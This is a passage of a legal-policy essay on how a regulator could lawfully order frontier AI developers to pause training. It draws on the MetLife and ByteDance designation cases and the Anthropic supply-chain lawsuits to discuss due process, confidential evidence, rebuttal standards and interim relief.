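MetLife got most of the record only after it sued. According to the Jim Hamilton blog (2015), the Council produced more than 80,000 pages in May 2015, nearly four times as many as MetLife had submitted. The Council withheld papers that state insurance regulators had given it and asked it not to disclose. A protective order that June released most of these, but Insurance Journal reported that only the government and MetLife's outside lawyers could see sensitive material.

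MetLife kept asking for the remaining documents. American Banker's *MetLife accuses FSOC of withholding documents* quotes its argument that the Council could not restrict the record through "side agreements" promising confidentiality to others. In December 2015, nearly a year after the designation, Judge Collyer ordered the Council to hand over 32 more documents. Both sides filed extra briefs about them, though Collyer later said she had not relied on the briefs. In 2018 she said that MetLife would have faced "specific due process harms" if it could not review the regulators' papers.

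An order to stop training affects the developer's business at once, so the official imposing a pause could hardly argue that it takes nothing from the company. Due process would probably apply, and US courts decide how much process is due by the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. A pause is costly to the developer and mistakes are quite possible, which favours more disclosure, while the danger of letting training continue favours acting quickly.

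### What stays sealed

The Council's duty of confidentiality did not determine what the court could publish. Collyer first issued the MetLife opinion under seal and gave both sides a week to propose redactions. Neither proposed any, and the full opinion became public on 7 April 2016, the date given in Paul, Weiss' *District Court Deals FSOC a Significant Blow by Rescinding MetLife’s Designation*. The Council had published its own 30-page explanation on the day it designated MetLife.

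More than two-thirds of the joint appendix, the selection of the record that the parties gave the judge, remained sealed or redacted. Better Markets asked Collyer to unseal it, and she refused. In August 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned her refusal. It held that Dodd-Frank required the Council to keep company data confidential but did not bind the courts. A judge must instead weigh six factors, including the public's need for the documents and the harm that disclosure would cause. The court also held that a judge reviewing a designation must examine the record, including the sealed parts.

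MetLife and the Council accepted at the hearing that, on their reading of the law, a court would have to redact even the central reasoning of its own opinion. The appeals judges thought Congress would not have changed such a basic practice without saying so. The Council also feared that companies would stop volunteering information. The judges answered that a company would still offer whatever might help it avoid designation, and that the Council could compel it to provide the rest.

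On reconsideration, Collyer kept about 2,300 pages sealed, though by then less than 1% of the text of the briefs was still hidden. Harmless-looking passages can be sensitive. For example, MetLife had mentioned General Electric's sale of part of its business. The sale was public knowledge, but publishing the passage would have revealed that MetLife was considering a similar breakup and hurt its position when it came to sell. A developer's account of how a pause would affect its funding or release plans might need the same protection.

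The published ByteDance judgment replaces some figures with ranges. It gives the company's market value as more than €75 billion and its user numbers for 2020 and 2021 as more than 45 million, so readers can still see that ByteDance passed the thresholds. The EU General Court also removed one word ByteDance had used to describe its condition as a challenger to larger platforms.

### Model tests, security findings and secret evidence

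No court has decided how these rules apply to evidence about AI models. By analogy, a developer should see everything about tests on its own system: which version the testers used, what tools they gave it, how many attempts they allowed, how they scored the results, and which runs failed. The official might withhold test questions still in use, because the developer could train its next model on them, but the judge should be able to see them. She would not need to repeat the tests, but she would have to check that the official's explanation did not run "counter to the evidence", in the words of an older Supreme Court decision.

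Evidence about another company would be the hardest to share. If the official names developer B for being close behind developer A, B cannot properly contest that comparison without knowing what A's model did and how testers measured it. But the results may contain A's trade secrets, and a full account of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it. The official could give B a summary with A's scores as ranges, the date of the tests and the amount of human help involved. B would learn less from ranges than ByteDance did, because ByteDance already knew its own figures.

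B's outside lawyers could see the full results under an order like the one in MetLife. The lawyers would also need independent technical experts, because they could not judge on their own whether the testers had set up both models fairly, and they could not show the results to B's engineers. Finding experts who work for neither company might take longer than the rest of the procedure, so the regulator should have a list of them ready.

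If inspectors find a weakness in B's network, B needs the details to answer the finding and fix the weakness, but publishing them would help attackers. The public version could state how serious the weakness was without explaining how to exploit it. If the evidence came from an intelligence agency that had watched thieves trying to steal models, some of it might be classified, and even B's lawyers might not be able to see that part.

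American courts have let the government rely on some secret evidence. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. The appeals court in Washington held that due process entitled the company to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. A national security case involving ByteDance suggests more caution. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring the sale of TikTok's American business, but declined to consider classified material that the government had filed without showing it to the company.

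The EU's Court of Justice was stricter in its 2013 judgment on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen. EU judges can ask for secret evidence and decide whether the reasons for secrecy are sound. If the authority will not produce the evidence, the judges decide the case on the material the person has seen. A pause decision would be safest in both the US and the EU if its unclassified reasons were enough to support it without any secret evidence.

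### The shortest procedure the rulings appear to support

Neither ruling sets a minimum time for a company to respond. ByteDance replied to the preliminary views within a week, but it complained about undisclosed points, so the court did not decide whether a week was enough. MetLife had far more time, and the judge did not rule on its objections to the process.

Together, the cases suggest that an official might be able to defend a procedure of about three weeks. The official would first send the developer a written notice with every ground for naming it, the evidence for each and the proposed terms of the pause. The developer would have a week to reply in writing. The two sides would then meet and agree on minutes, since ByteDance's own minutes helped to defeat one of its complaints. If the reply led the official to a new fact or theory, the developer would get a few more days to answer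 it. The official would then issue a decision that responds to the developer's main points, along with a public version, and close the record the same day. This is an inference from a case about a social network, and a judge could reasonably want more time for a decision that stops a company's work.

Some dangers would require action in less than three weeks. Dodd-Frank has an emergency route, not used against MetLife, that lets the Council skip the usual notice and hearing if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree. The Council must then tell the company within 24 hours and, if the company requests a hearing, hold it within 15 days of the request. Outside finance, the Supreme Court upheld a comparable power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Federal inspectors could order a coal mine to stop work immediately if it endangered the public, and the Court allowed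 this because the law gave them specific criteria and gave the operator a prompt hearing afterwards. Closing a mine is closer to a pause than either designation is. A provisional order lasting about 45 days, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would leave time to complete the three-week procedure before the order expired.

A challenger would probably first attack the one-week reply period, pointing out that ByteDance had months of meetings before its notification. The regulator could answer this objection by meeting the leading developers regularly and collecting their test results before any threshold finding. That would give up the secrecy the Council had in its early screening, and a developer that expected to be named might rush to finish a training run. A duty to report large runs before they start would reduce that risk.

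B would next challenge the use of other companies' evidence, especially if its own staff had seen only a summary. The official could best guard against this by relying mainly on B's results and using A's only to show what the dangerous level looks like.

Collyer's objection at the hearing, that there was no neutral judge, would also come up again. The Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that one body may both investigate and decide without automatically violating due process, so the objection alone might not succeed. It would be stronger after a provisional order, because the officials hearing the developer would already have stopped its work and might be reluctant to admit a mistake. The statute could assign the hearing to someone who had no part in the provisional order and has the power to lift it.

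## Answering the company's rebuttal

A developer that receives notice of a proposed pause will often reply that the legal test does not apply to it. If the law uses a presumption, the official may have only a week or two to decide whether the reply is strong enough to prevent or delay the designation. ByteDance's case is the fullest guide to that decision. In its July 2023 notification, ByteDance maintained that TikTok was a video-sharing platform, not a social network, and that the company did not meet the threshold based on three years of user numbers. In court it dropped both points, accepted that it met every threshold, and argued mainly that it had rebutted the presumptions.

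### How strong a rebuttal must be

Article 3(5) of the DMA lets the Commission reject a company's arguments without a market investigation if those arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. In some decisions the Commission has also recognised some arguments as strong enough to end the matter at once, because they show "clearly and comprehensively" that the company does not meet the requirements.

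ByteDance argued that the Commission had applied too strict a standard by requiring "convincing" evidence. It said an investigation should follow whenever there were doubts about whether a company was a gatekeeper, or prima facie evidence that it was not, meaning evidence that would support a finding if unanswered. The General Court of the European Union disagreed in paragraphs 57 to 72 of its judgment. It held that the legislature had set the standard itself, and that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" showed it was a high one. Raising doubts is therefore not enough, and a company has to call the presumptions into question with a high degree of plausibility.

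The judges also indicated that the Commission would have demanded more than the DMA requires if "convincing" had meant evidence that definitively disproved a presumption. But the word appeared only once, the Commission used the statutory wording everywhere else, and the judges found no sign that it had applied a stricter test in practice. An official could avoid this dispute by using the statute's wording throughout the decision.

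A company therefore needs a well-supported case but not final proof, since a market investigation exists to settle the question. The court did not express the standard as a percentage. An official has to judge plausibility from the quality of the evidence, including whether the company has supplied the facts it is best placed to know.

### Which evidence counts

Recital 23, part of the DMA's explanatory text, limits the Commission to evidence that directly relates to the numerical criteria. Its examples include how far a company's user numbers exceed the thresholds, how important its service is within its category, and how many years it has met the thresholds. ByteDance said the Commission had used this passage to reject arguments not expressed in figures.

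In the ByteDance case, the court held that a company may use arguments that are not about quantity if they relate directly to one or more of the presumptions. It pointed out that the legal requirements behind the thresholds, such as being an "important gateway", are not numbers, and that figures often support arguments that are not about quantity. The examples in the recital are also not a complete list. The only one that concerns a durable position is the number of years over the thresholds, which is almost the same as the threshold itself. A company limited to that example could never rebut the presumption of a durable position, and the DMA requires that it be able to.

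A company cannot dispute how the Commission has defined the market, as it might in a competition case, or argue that its conduct makes services more efficient. The court also let the Commission disregard general arguments at the end of ByteDance's notification, including that the DMA was meant to help challengers like TikTok and that the cost of complying would make it harder to expand into new markets. The judges held that these were claims about the purpose of the law and that none of them addressed a particular presumption.

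The form of the rebuttal also matters. The Commission's procedural rules require a company to set out its arguments in an annex to the notification and identify which of the three legal requirements each one addresses. ByteDance lost some evidence because of this. It had given the Commission a table of competing services to show that TikTok was not an important gateway. When it relied on similar data in court to show that its position was not durable, the judges refused to consider the data, partly because ByteDance had not used the table for that purpose before the Commission.

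### ByteDance's arguments and the answers

ByteDance mainly argued that its low EU turnover showed it had no significant impact on the EU market. The court explained that the DMA uses turnover and market value as alternatives because high turnover indicates that a company already makes money from its EU users, while a high market value indicates that it could soon do so. For that reason, the court held in paragraph 92 that the Commission had been wrong to dismiss the turnover figure.

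The judges rejected ByteDance's other evidence on this point. ByteDance said TikTok earned significant advertising revenue in only some member states, but did not explain why it mattered that most of the money came from some of the most populous ones. It also relied on TikTok's EU financial results since the current version launched in August 2018 (the published judgment redacts them). The judges replied that TikTok was then at an early stage of making money and was still investing to attract users and advertisers.

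ByteDance next argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no ecosystem of linked services to keep people on TikTok. The court found that ByteDance had not supported this claim. A company does not have to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but ByteDance could easily have listed its services in the EU and explained how they were connected, and nobody was better placed to do so. The judges added that a service can be an important gateway without an ecosystem. TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram only four years after its launch.

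ByteDance also argued that its users were not tied to TikTok because they were active on several platforms (multi-homing). About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook, but only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok. ByteDance took this imbalance as a sign that users were tied to the older networks but not to TikTok.

The court's simpler explanation for the overlap in users was that Facebook and Instagram were well established before TikTok arrived, so most people who joined it already had accounts there. In ByteDance's own data, more than 65% of the users of every network listed also used two others. If such overlap were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers them. The data also did not show how much time people spent on each platform. A business can reach people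 on TikTok only by having a TikTok account, so TikTok can be an important channel without being the only one.

ByteDance took its argument about scale further in court, telling the judges that TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, Reddit and LinkedIn. The judges refused to consider the figure because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission, and said it would have been a poor comparison anyway, since YouTube is a video-sharing service under the DMA. They also held that TikTok's size could not be assessed at a single moment, because its user numbers had risen so quickly.

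ByteDance's last main claim was that it could not be a gatekeeper because it was a challenger to the established companies. Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's short videos with Reels and Shorts, which had grown fast, and many users and advertisers had left TikTok. The court held that a company's position can be "entrenched and durable" without being unassailable. More people had joined TikTok than had left. Competition from Meta and Alphabet did little to help ByteDance's case because both are gatekeepers, and the DMA is especially concerned with whether companies that are not gatekeepers can compete. TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but the judges saw no reason why a challenger could not later become a gatekeeper.

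Finally, ByteDance complained that the Commission had considered its arguments one at a time and never together. The judges rejected this complaint because ByteDance did not identify any conclusion that would have changed. A developer with several modest arguments should explain how they support each other, and the official would be wise to add a paragraph considering them together.

### Errors that did not change the result

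EU courts annul a decision for an error only if the error could have had a decisive effect on the outcome. In paragraphs 111 to 117, the court gave three reasons why the mistake about turnover could not have had that effect. First, the mistake affected only one paragraph of the Commission's reasoning, and ByteDance had not shown errors in the others. Second, low turnover was not enough by itself to rebut the presumption, and every argument that might have added to it had failed. Third, there was still evidence that ByteDance could make money from its EU users in the near future, since its market value was well above the threshold and its user numbers and turnover were still rising.

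The Commission made a similar mistake about advertising. ByteDance had argued that low advertising revenue showed that TikTok mattered little to businesses. The Commission called this irrelevant because the DMA treats online advertising and social networks as separate kinds of service. The court disagreed, since both operate on the same TikTok platform and some advertisers are also business users of the network. But the error made no difference, because the Commission had also found the evidence too weak, and that ground was sound. Businesses can also reach customers on TikTok by posting videos or paying influencers, and ByteDance's figures on how actively businesses used TikTok covered only those that had formally registered.

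In MetLife, by contrast, the Council's errors were fatal because it had to prove the threat itself. Once Collyer rejected its reasoning on vulnerability and losses, it had little other support. The Commission could get an argument wrong and still rely on the thresholds, which ByteDance admitted it had met. If Dodd-Frank had presumed that an insurer of MetLife's size was a threat unless the company showed otherwise, the same gaps in the Council's reasoning might have mattered much less.

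The annulment of Meta's Marketplace designation showed that a presumption does not protect a regulator from every error. The fault there concerned what kind of service Marketplace was, which could not be determined from user numbers. An official relying on a computing threshold should therefore take most care over the facts that bring a developer within the law, such as how much computation it used and for which model. An error there would be harder to excuse than a poor answer to one of the developer's weaker arguments.

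### Rebuttals that succeeded

On the day it designated ByteDance, the Commission accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser without an investigation. It agreed that they were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. Samsung had no other service that qualified, so it was not designated a gatekeeper.

The Commission investigated Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and Microsoft Advertising) and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them. In its statement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services*, it promised to keep monitoring the market for these services. In October 2024, after another investigation, it decided not to designate the social network X.

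ByteDance used the Microsoft decisions to argue that it had been treated unfairly. It pointed out that the Commission had accepted that neither Edge nor Bing was an important gateway, although Edge had a 12% market share, against 60.5% for Google's Chrome, and Bing handled 10% of desktop searches. ByteDance put TikTok's share at 5% to 10%, below Edge's.

The General Court of the European Union replied that the situations were not comparable. Microsoft had given the Commission data showing that Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome, and that Bing had 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. TikTok was half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and ByteDance had not supplied similar data with its notification. Browsers and search engines are also different services from social networks, and ByteDance had not explained why the Commission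 should judge them in the same way.

The company's third and last ground was a breach of equal treatment, which in EU law bars an authority from treating comparable cases differently, or different cases alike, without an objective reason. The court dismissed this ground with the rest of the action. Other parts of the judgment indicate that the argument is hard to win. The Commission must assess each company on its own circumstances and is not bound by its decisions about others, and the courts are not bound by its past practice either. A company that wants the same result as another must show that it is in the same position, using evidence it gave the regulator at the time.

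Opera Norway, which makes a rival browser, sued over the decision not to label Microsoft Edge a gatekeeper. It argued that Windows users must go through Edge to download any other browser, so Edge was a gateway even if few of them kept using it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The General Court dismissed the action on 2 September 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24*).

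ABC Color's *Justicia europea avala excluir al navegador Edge de requisitos más duros* (2026) summarises the court's reasons. The Commission was entitled to rely on how little people used Edge compared with other browsers. It could also take into account that Edge runs on the Blink browser engine, which limits Microsoft's independent control over essential parts of the service. And it could conclude that preinstalling Edge on Windows computers did not make it an important gateway.

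The ruling is useful to an official who accepts a rebuttal, because it shows that judges will defer to a reasoned decision in the company's favour. But such decisions can still be challenged in court. ABC Color reports that the judges let Opera sue because the decision affected it "directly and individually", although Opera had no obligations under the DMA. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) adds that Opera had to pay the costs of both the Commission and Microsoft, which might discourage others from suing.

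### The appeal and the Advocate General's opinion

The standard of proof is still in dispute because ByteDance appealed the General Court's judgment, although Wolters Kluwer's commentary *The DMA's little piece of heaven* credited the court with settling it "once and for all". MLex's *ByteDance's appeal over TikTok’s gatekeeper status published by top EU court* (2024) reported that the company also accused the court of distorting the evidence and of applying the wrong legal test to multi-homing and to how much businesses use TikTok.

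The Court of Justice heard the appeal on 12 May 2026 in its Grand Chamber, which it reserves for important cases. *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, a Wolters Kluwer report on the hearing, describes the "high degree of plausibility" standard as one of ByteDance's main objections and the first legal error it asked the court to correct. ByteDance's lawyers argued that the Commission was using the presumptions so aggressively that a law meant for entrenched companies was being applied to challengers too. The Commission answered that the law was meant to apply before a platform became untouchable, so TikTok's rapid growth was a reason to designate it, according to Courthouse News.

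Advocate General Biondi sided with the Commission on 15 October. Schrepel reports that Biondi spent the first 57 of his 186 points on the standard of proof. He kept the "high degree of plausibility" test but described the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" as "unfortunate". He restated the test as requiring a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" in their ability to rebut the presumption.

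It is unclear whether that restatement makes a rebuttal easier. Without "exceptionally", the Commission has less room to assume that successful rebuttals will be rare. But a regulator can find some weakness in almost any argument, and companies and regulators could end up arguing about what "easily identifiable" means. An official who rejected a rebuttal under this test would do well to identify the weakness and explain why it mattered.

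Under the DMA, the Commission "may" open a market investigation once a company meets the standard. In Biondi's view, it must investigate before it can reject the company's arguments. The General Court had not gone that far. If the Court of Justice agrees with him, the Commission's discretion will lie mainly in judging how strong the arguments are, and companies will have more reason to challenge that judgement.

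ByteDance had cited competition cases in which companies could put new evidence before the General Court. Biondi answered that under the DMA, everything meant to rebut a presumption has to come with the notification, and nothing later will count. The Straits Times reported that he also agreed that use of other networks does not in itself show that TikTok is not an important gateway.

Schrepel, who writes on competition law, objects that the DMA, as Biondi interprets it, puts the burden of proof on the company, applies a higher standard of proof, and bars the company from producing new evidence in court. The usual EU law against abuse of a dominant position does none of these things. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. He also found that Biondi cited no case for its rules on how to prove or rebut dominance.

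He does not call this a mistake by Biondi, since he thinks the DMA was designed this way. His criticism is therefore more of the legislature than of the court, and an official applying a pause law would not have to answer it. But developers could use it to argue against applying the same standard to a pause. They could say that judges accepted an unusual burden on companies in a law about fair competition between platforms, and that stopping a company's work needs stronger justification. The reply would be that a legislature can choose a demanding standard where waiting for proof is dangerous.

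The Court of Justice has yet to rule and could still adopt ByteDance's view. If doubts were enough to require an investigation, the Commission would have to open one for most companies that submitted a serious argument. A presumption would then save a regulator much less time, and an American or European drafter who wanted a fast pause would need to write the higher standard explicitly into the statute.

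### A developer above the threshold

A law might presume that any developer that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation could reach the dangerous level within nine months, and let developers rebut that presumption under the DMA's standard. No court has considered such a law, so cases about browsers and social networks can only suggest how judges would treat a developer's arguments.

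A developer would probably first argue that its models are weaker than the leader's. An official would have to consider this, because it concerns what the law presumes. How much weaker they need to be is a matter of judgement. A similar argument succeeded for Edge, at a tenth of Chrome's size, and failed for TikTok, at half of Facebook's. Test scores are harder to compare than user numbers, because half the leader's score may reflect a small difference in ability or a large one. The time lag is probably a better measure. If the developer's newest model only matched what the leader's could do 14 months earlier, and the gap had grown over its last three releases, the case would look more like Edge's. If it was five months behind and catching up, the case would look more like TikTok's.

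The evidence would have to cover unreleased models. A developer that sent only the public scores of the product it sells would repeat the mistake ByteDance made about its ecosystem, by leaving out facts it knew better than anyone. The official would also need the testing methods, since a developer that wants to appear weak has a reason to test its model carelessly. A developer that gave independent testers access to its current model would have a much more plausible case.

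A developer could also say that the computing figure overstates its capabilities, perhaps because it trained a weather model or because a run failed and produced nothing useful. These arguments bear directly on the threshold and deserve an answer even if the developer gives no precise figures. A company that mainly adapts another developer's model might rely on the Edge ruling to argue that it does not control the technology on which its progress depends. That argument seems weaker for a pause than it was for a browser, because an adapted model can be dangerous whoever built the original. It would be stronger if the company had no means of training a comparable model itself.

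Rapid growth would almost certainly not help a laboratory's rebuttal. A young laboratory might say that it started from nothing two years ago and is only challenging the leaders, but the faster it has improved, the more likely it is to reach the dangerous level soon. Losing senior researchers to rivals resembles TikTok's loss of users, and would count only if it had slowed the laboratory's progress. Evidence that progress had slowed for any reason, such as two successive training runs that brought little improvement, would be worth considering.

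The argument that a developer has few users is harder to assess. A model's capabilities do not depend on how many people pay for it, so the official could probably disregard user numbers if the presumption is about capability alone. But the Commission's mistake over advertising is a reason for care. If the legal test also covers how a dangerous capability could reach the public, a developer with 200 business customers and no public release might have a relevant point. The Commission's decision in ByteDance's case survived on an alternative ground, so the official could give two replies, first that user numbers don't measure capability, and second that a model can be stolen or cause damage inside the company even if it has no users.

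Evidence that customers also use other companies' models would fail for a similar reason. It might matter in a competition dispute, but it does not suggest that a model is less capable.

Claims that a pause would be expensive, or would help larger rivals, look like ByteDance's general arguments about the purpose of the DMA, so an official could leave them out of the ruling on the rebuttal. In the United States, though, the official should still answer them in the part of the decision about cost. Safeguards do not rebut a presumption about capability, because a developer with excellent safeguards may have a model that is just as capable. If the legislature wants safeguards to count, it should make them a separate ground for exemption and state what a developer has to prove.

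The DMA's rule on timing would need to change. A platform's user numbers for the past three years are settled by the time it files its notification, but an AI developer's position can change within months. A developer that could rely only on the material it filed when it first crossed the threshold might face a pause based on year-old evidence. The law could require developers to file their arguments when they report a large training run, update them after each major new model, and add anything recent in their reply to the notice of a pause. The official would then have most of the evidence before an emergency began, and it would be fair to refuse anything that appeared for the first time in court.

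The law should also specify what happens when a rebuttal is strong enough to investigate. According to the Wolters Kluwer hearing report, every company that went through a market investigation after a rebuttal avoided the DMA's duties for its service. This suggests that the decision to investigate often determines the outcome, though the Commission may simply have investigated strong cases. An AI regulator could make the inquiry much shorter than the Commission's five months, because testers can examine a model directly. The law might give them two weeks to run a fixed set of tests on the developer's latest system, and forbid the developer from starting a larger training run in the meantime.

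An official who accepts one developer's rebuttal should expect others to cite it. A developer that is six months behind the leader will ask why it must stop when another, seven months behind, may continue. The official's best protection is to write down the cutoff and the reasons for it.

A developer bound by a pause might also sue over the decision to leave a rival out, as Opera did over Edge. It could argue that the decision harms it directly, because the rival can keep training while it cannot. Whether a court would hear the case depends on the country and its law, but the official should give full reasons for accepting a rebuttal as well as for rejecting one. The exemption should expire, for example when the rival finishes its next large training run, because the evidence that justified it may be out of date by then.

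## Time in court, interim relief and what happens afterwards

A developer that fails to persuade the official can sue, but suing does not suspend the decision. MetLife and ByteDance both remained designated while judges considered their cases, and each case lasted far longer than a 90-day pause would. The most important ruling for a halted developer may be an early one on interim relief, a court order that suspends a decision until the judges rule on the whole case.

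### How long the cases took

MetLife sued on 13 January 2015, 26 days after its designation, and won on 30 March 2016. The government's appeal ran for another 21 months and ended without a ruling. ByteDance sued 72 days after its designation. The General Court agreed to use its expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), and ruled after eight months. ByteDance appealed in September 2024, and the appeal was still undecided in early December 2026.

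Two newer lawsuits show that US courts can move faster. Anthropic filed both on 9 March 2026, after the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. The table counts days from each lawsuit's filing.

| Ruling | Date | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California, preliminary injunction | 26 March 2026 | 17 |
| Anthropic in Washington, refusal of a stay | 8 April 2026 | 30 |
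| ByteDance, refusal of interim relief | 9 February 2024 | 85 |
| Anthropic in California, final judgment | 27 August 2026 | 171 |
| Anthropic in Washington, final judgment | 25 September 2026 | 200 |
| ByteDance, judgment of the General Court | 17 July 2024 | 244 |
| MetLife, judgment of the trial court | 30 March 2016 | 442 |

Every final judgment took more than 90 days. If the official renewed a 90-day order once, a judgment as fast as the California one would come nine days before the order ended. A judgment as slow as MetLife's would come during the fifth 90-day period.

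AI models changed a great deal over similar spans in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best leading model at 0.5% when the test came out in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By 3 September, when Anthropic was still waiting for its judgment in Washington, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time, measured in skilled human working time, was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the length would almost quadruple in ByteDance's eight months and grow about elevenfold while MetLife waited. By the time a court gave final judgment on a pause,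 developers would probably have replaced the models it covered.

The pause might also have ended by then. US courts normally dismiss a case as moot once nothing remains to decide, but they make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and end too soon for a court to resolve. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied the exception to government contracts that lasted less than two years. A developer that expected to be named again could probably rely on the exception, so letting an order expire might not end the lawsuit.

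### Interim relief in the European Union

EU courts presume that the institutions' decisions are lawful, so they suspend them only exceptionally. The EU General Court's *Order of the President of the General Court* (2024), which rejected ByteDance's request for suspension, sets out the conditions. A company must show a prima facie case, meaning that its challenge appears at first sight to have a basis in fact and law. It must also show urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the main judgment. The judge may then weigh the competing interests.

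ByteDance applied for interim relief on 20 November 2023, four days after suing. It mainly wanted to be exempted from the DMA's rules of conduct for new products and features, or at least from the rule on combining users' personal data across services, and did not ask the court to suspend the whole designation. It also objected to giving the Commission an independently audited description of how TikTok profiles its users, and to publishing any of it. The duties were due to begin on 6 March 2024. President Marc van der Woude dismissed the request on 9 February without a hearing. He considered only urgency and did not need to decide whether ByteDance had a prima facie case.

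ByteDance argued that the audit would reveal its commercial strategy to rivals. The President answered that the full description would go only to the Commission and the EU's data protection board. ByteDance would write the public overview and could leave out business secrets. ByteDance had also referred to confidential information without explaining what it was or how valuable it would be to competitors.

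ByteDance's claim about personal data failed partly because the DMA allows a gatekeeper to combine data if users consent. ByteDance assumed that a large share of TikTok's users would refuse, but gave no evidence for this.

The President also treated the harm from the data rule as purely financial. EU judges generally regard financial harm as reparable, since a company that wins its case can sue for damages. They make exceptions if the loss would threaten the company's financial viability before judgment, substantially affect its market share, or be impossible to quantify. ByteDance supplied almost no figures, and it said the harm could not be quantified even though it had submitted an estimate. It had not shown that rivals would take the market irreversibly before the court ruled, and the President noted that the main case was already on the expedited track. ByteDance also had not asked the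 Commission to suspend the data rule under Article 9 of the DMA, which allows suspension when a duty endangers a company's viability.

A pause law might include a similar route for exemptions. A developer that went to court without first seeking an exemption would then have a weaker claim to urgency, and the official could grant exemptions where the order did needless damage.

The President took 81 days to decide ByteDance's request, almost as long as a 90-day pause. He can suspend a decision immediately while he considers a request, but ByteDance asked him to do so only if he could not rule by 6 March. A halted developer would presumably ask for that on the first day.

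### Interim relief in the United States

A company that sues in a US district court can ask for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm otherwise, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would be in the public interest. If the law sends the challenge straight to an appeals court, the company asks for a stay instead. Judges then consider nearly the same four factors under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), and they treat hardship to the government and the public interest as one question when the government is the opposing party.

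American courts are more divided than EU courts about financial harm. A company generally cannot recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful regulatory order, so money lost during a lawsuit may never be recovered. The appeals court in Washington held in *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985) that economic loss is not irreparable by itself, though a loss that threatens the existence of the business can be. The Supreme Court gave financial loss more weight in 2021, when it let a ruling against a federal halt on evictions take effect, partly because landlords had no guarantee of recovering the rent they were losing.

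In either system, a halted developer could show irreparable harm more easily than ByteDance could. ByteDance kept running TikTok and feared what the new duties might do to its future products. A developer under a pause would have to stop work the day the order took effect, so the harm would be immediate. A later judgment could not give back the lost months. Money might not restore the developer's position either if rivals outside the order had used those months to release better models or hire away its researchers, and nobody could reliably estimate what an unfinished model would have earned. A small laboratory with one product might show that it would run out of money before the judgment.

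The official could answer some of this. If the order also bound the developer's closest rivals, the developer would fall less far behind them. A large company would still have income from its existing models. The official could also limit the order to the dangerous work, which would weaken the claim that the pause was ruining the developer.

Even if the developer proved irreparable harm, the judge would also consider what might happen if training continued. No court has had to compare a developer's lost lead with the risk of a catastrophe. The comparison would probably favour the official if the record supported the threshold finding and explained why this developer might reach the same level within weeks. The official needs a complete record on the first day because a court can rule quickly. The California court ruled on Anthropic's request after 17 days.

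### The designation of Anthropic

The Anthropic cases show US courts reviewing a decision to designate an AI developer, though the government was acting as a customer and not imposing a pause. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before.

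Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged its designation under this statute in the federal district court in northern California. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged its designation under that statute directly in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

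In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that it had violated due process by giving the company no notice or chance to respond before the decision, although the matter was not urgent.

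Lin also held that the designation fell outside the statute, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The law required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained only a bare statement that they were not. The department's regulations required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic wrote it instead. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless.

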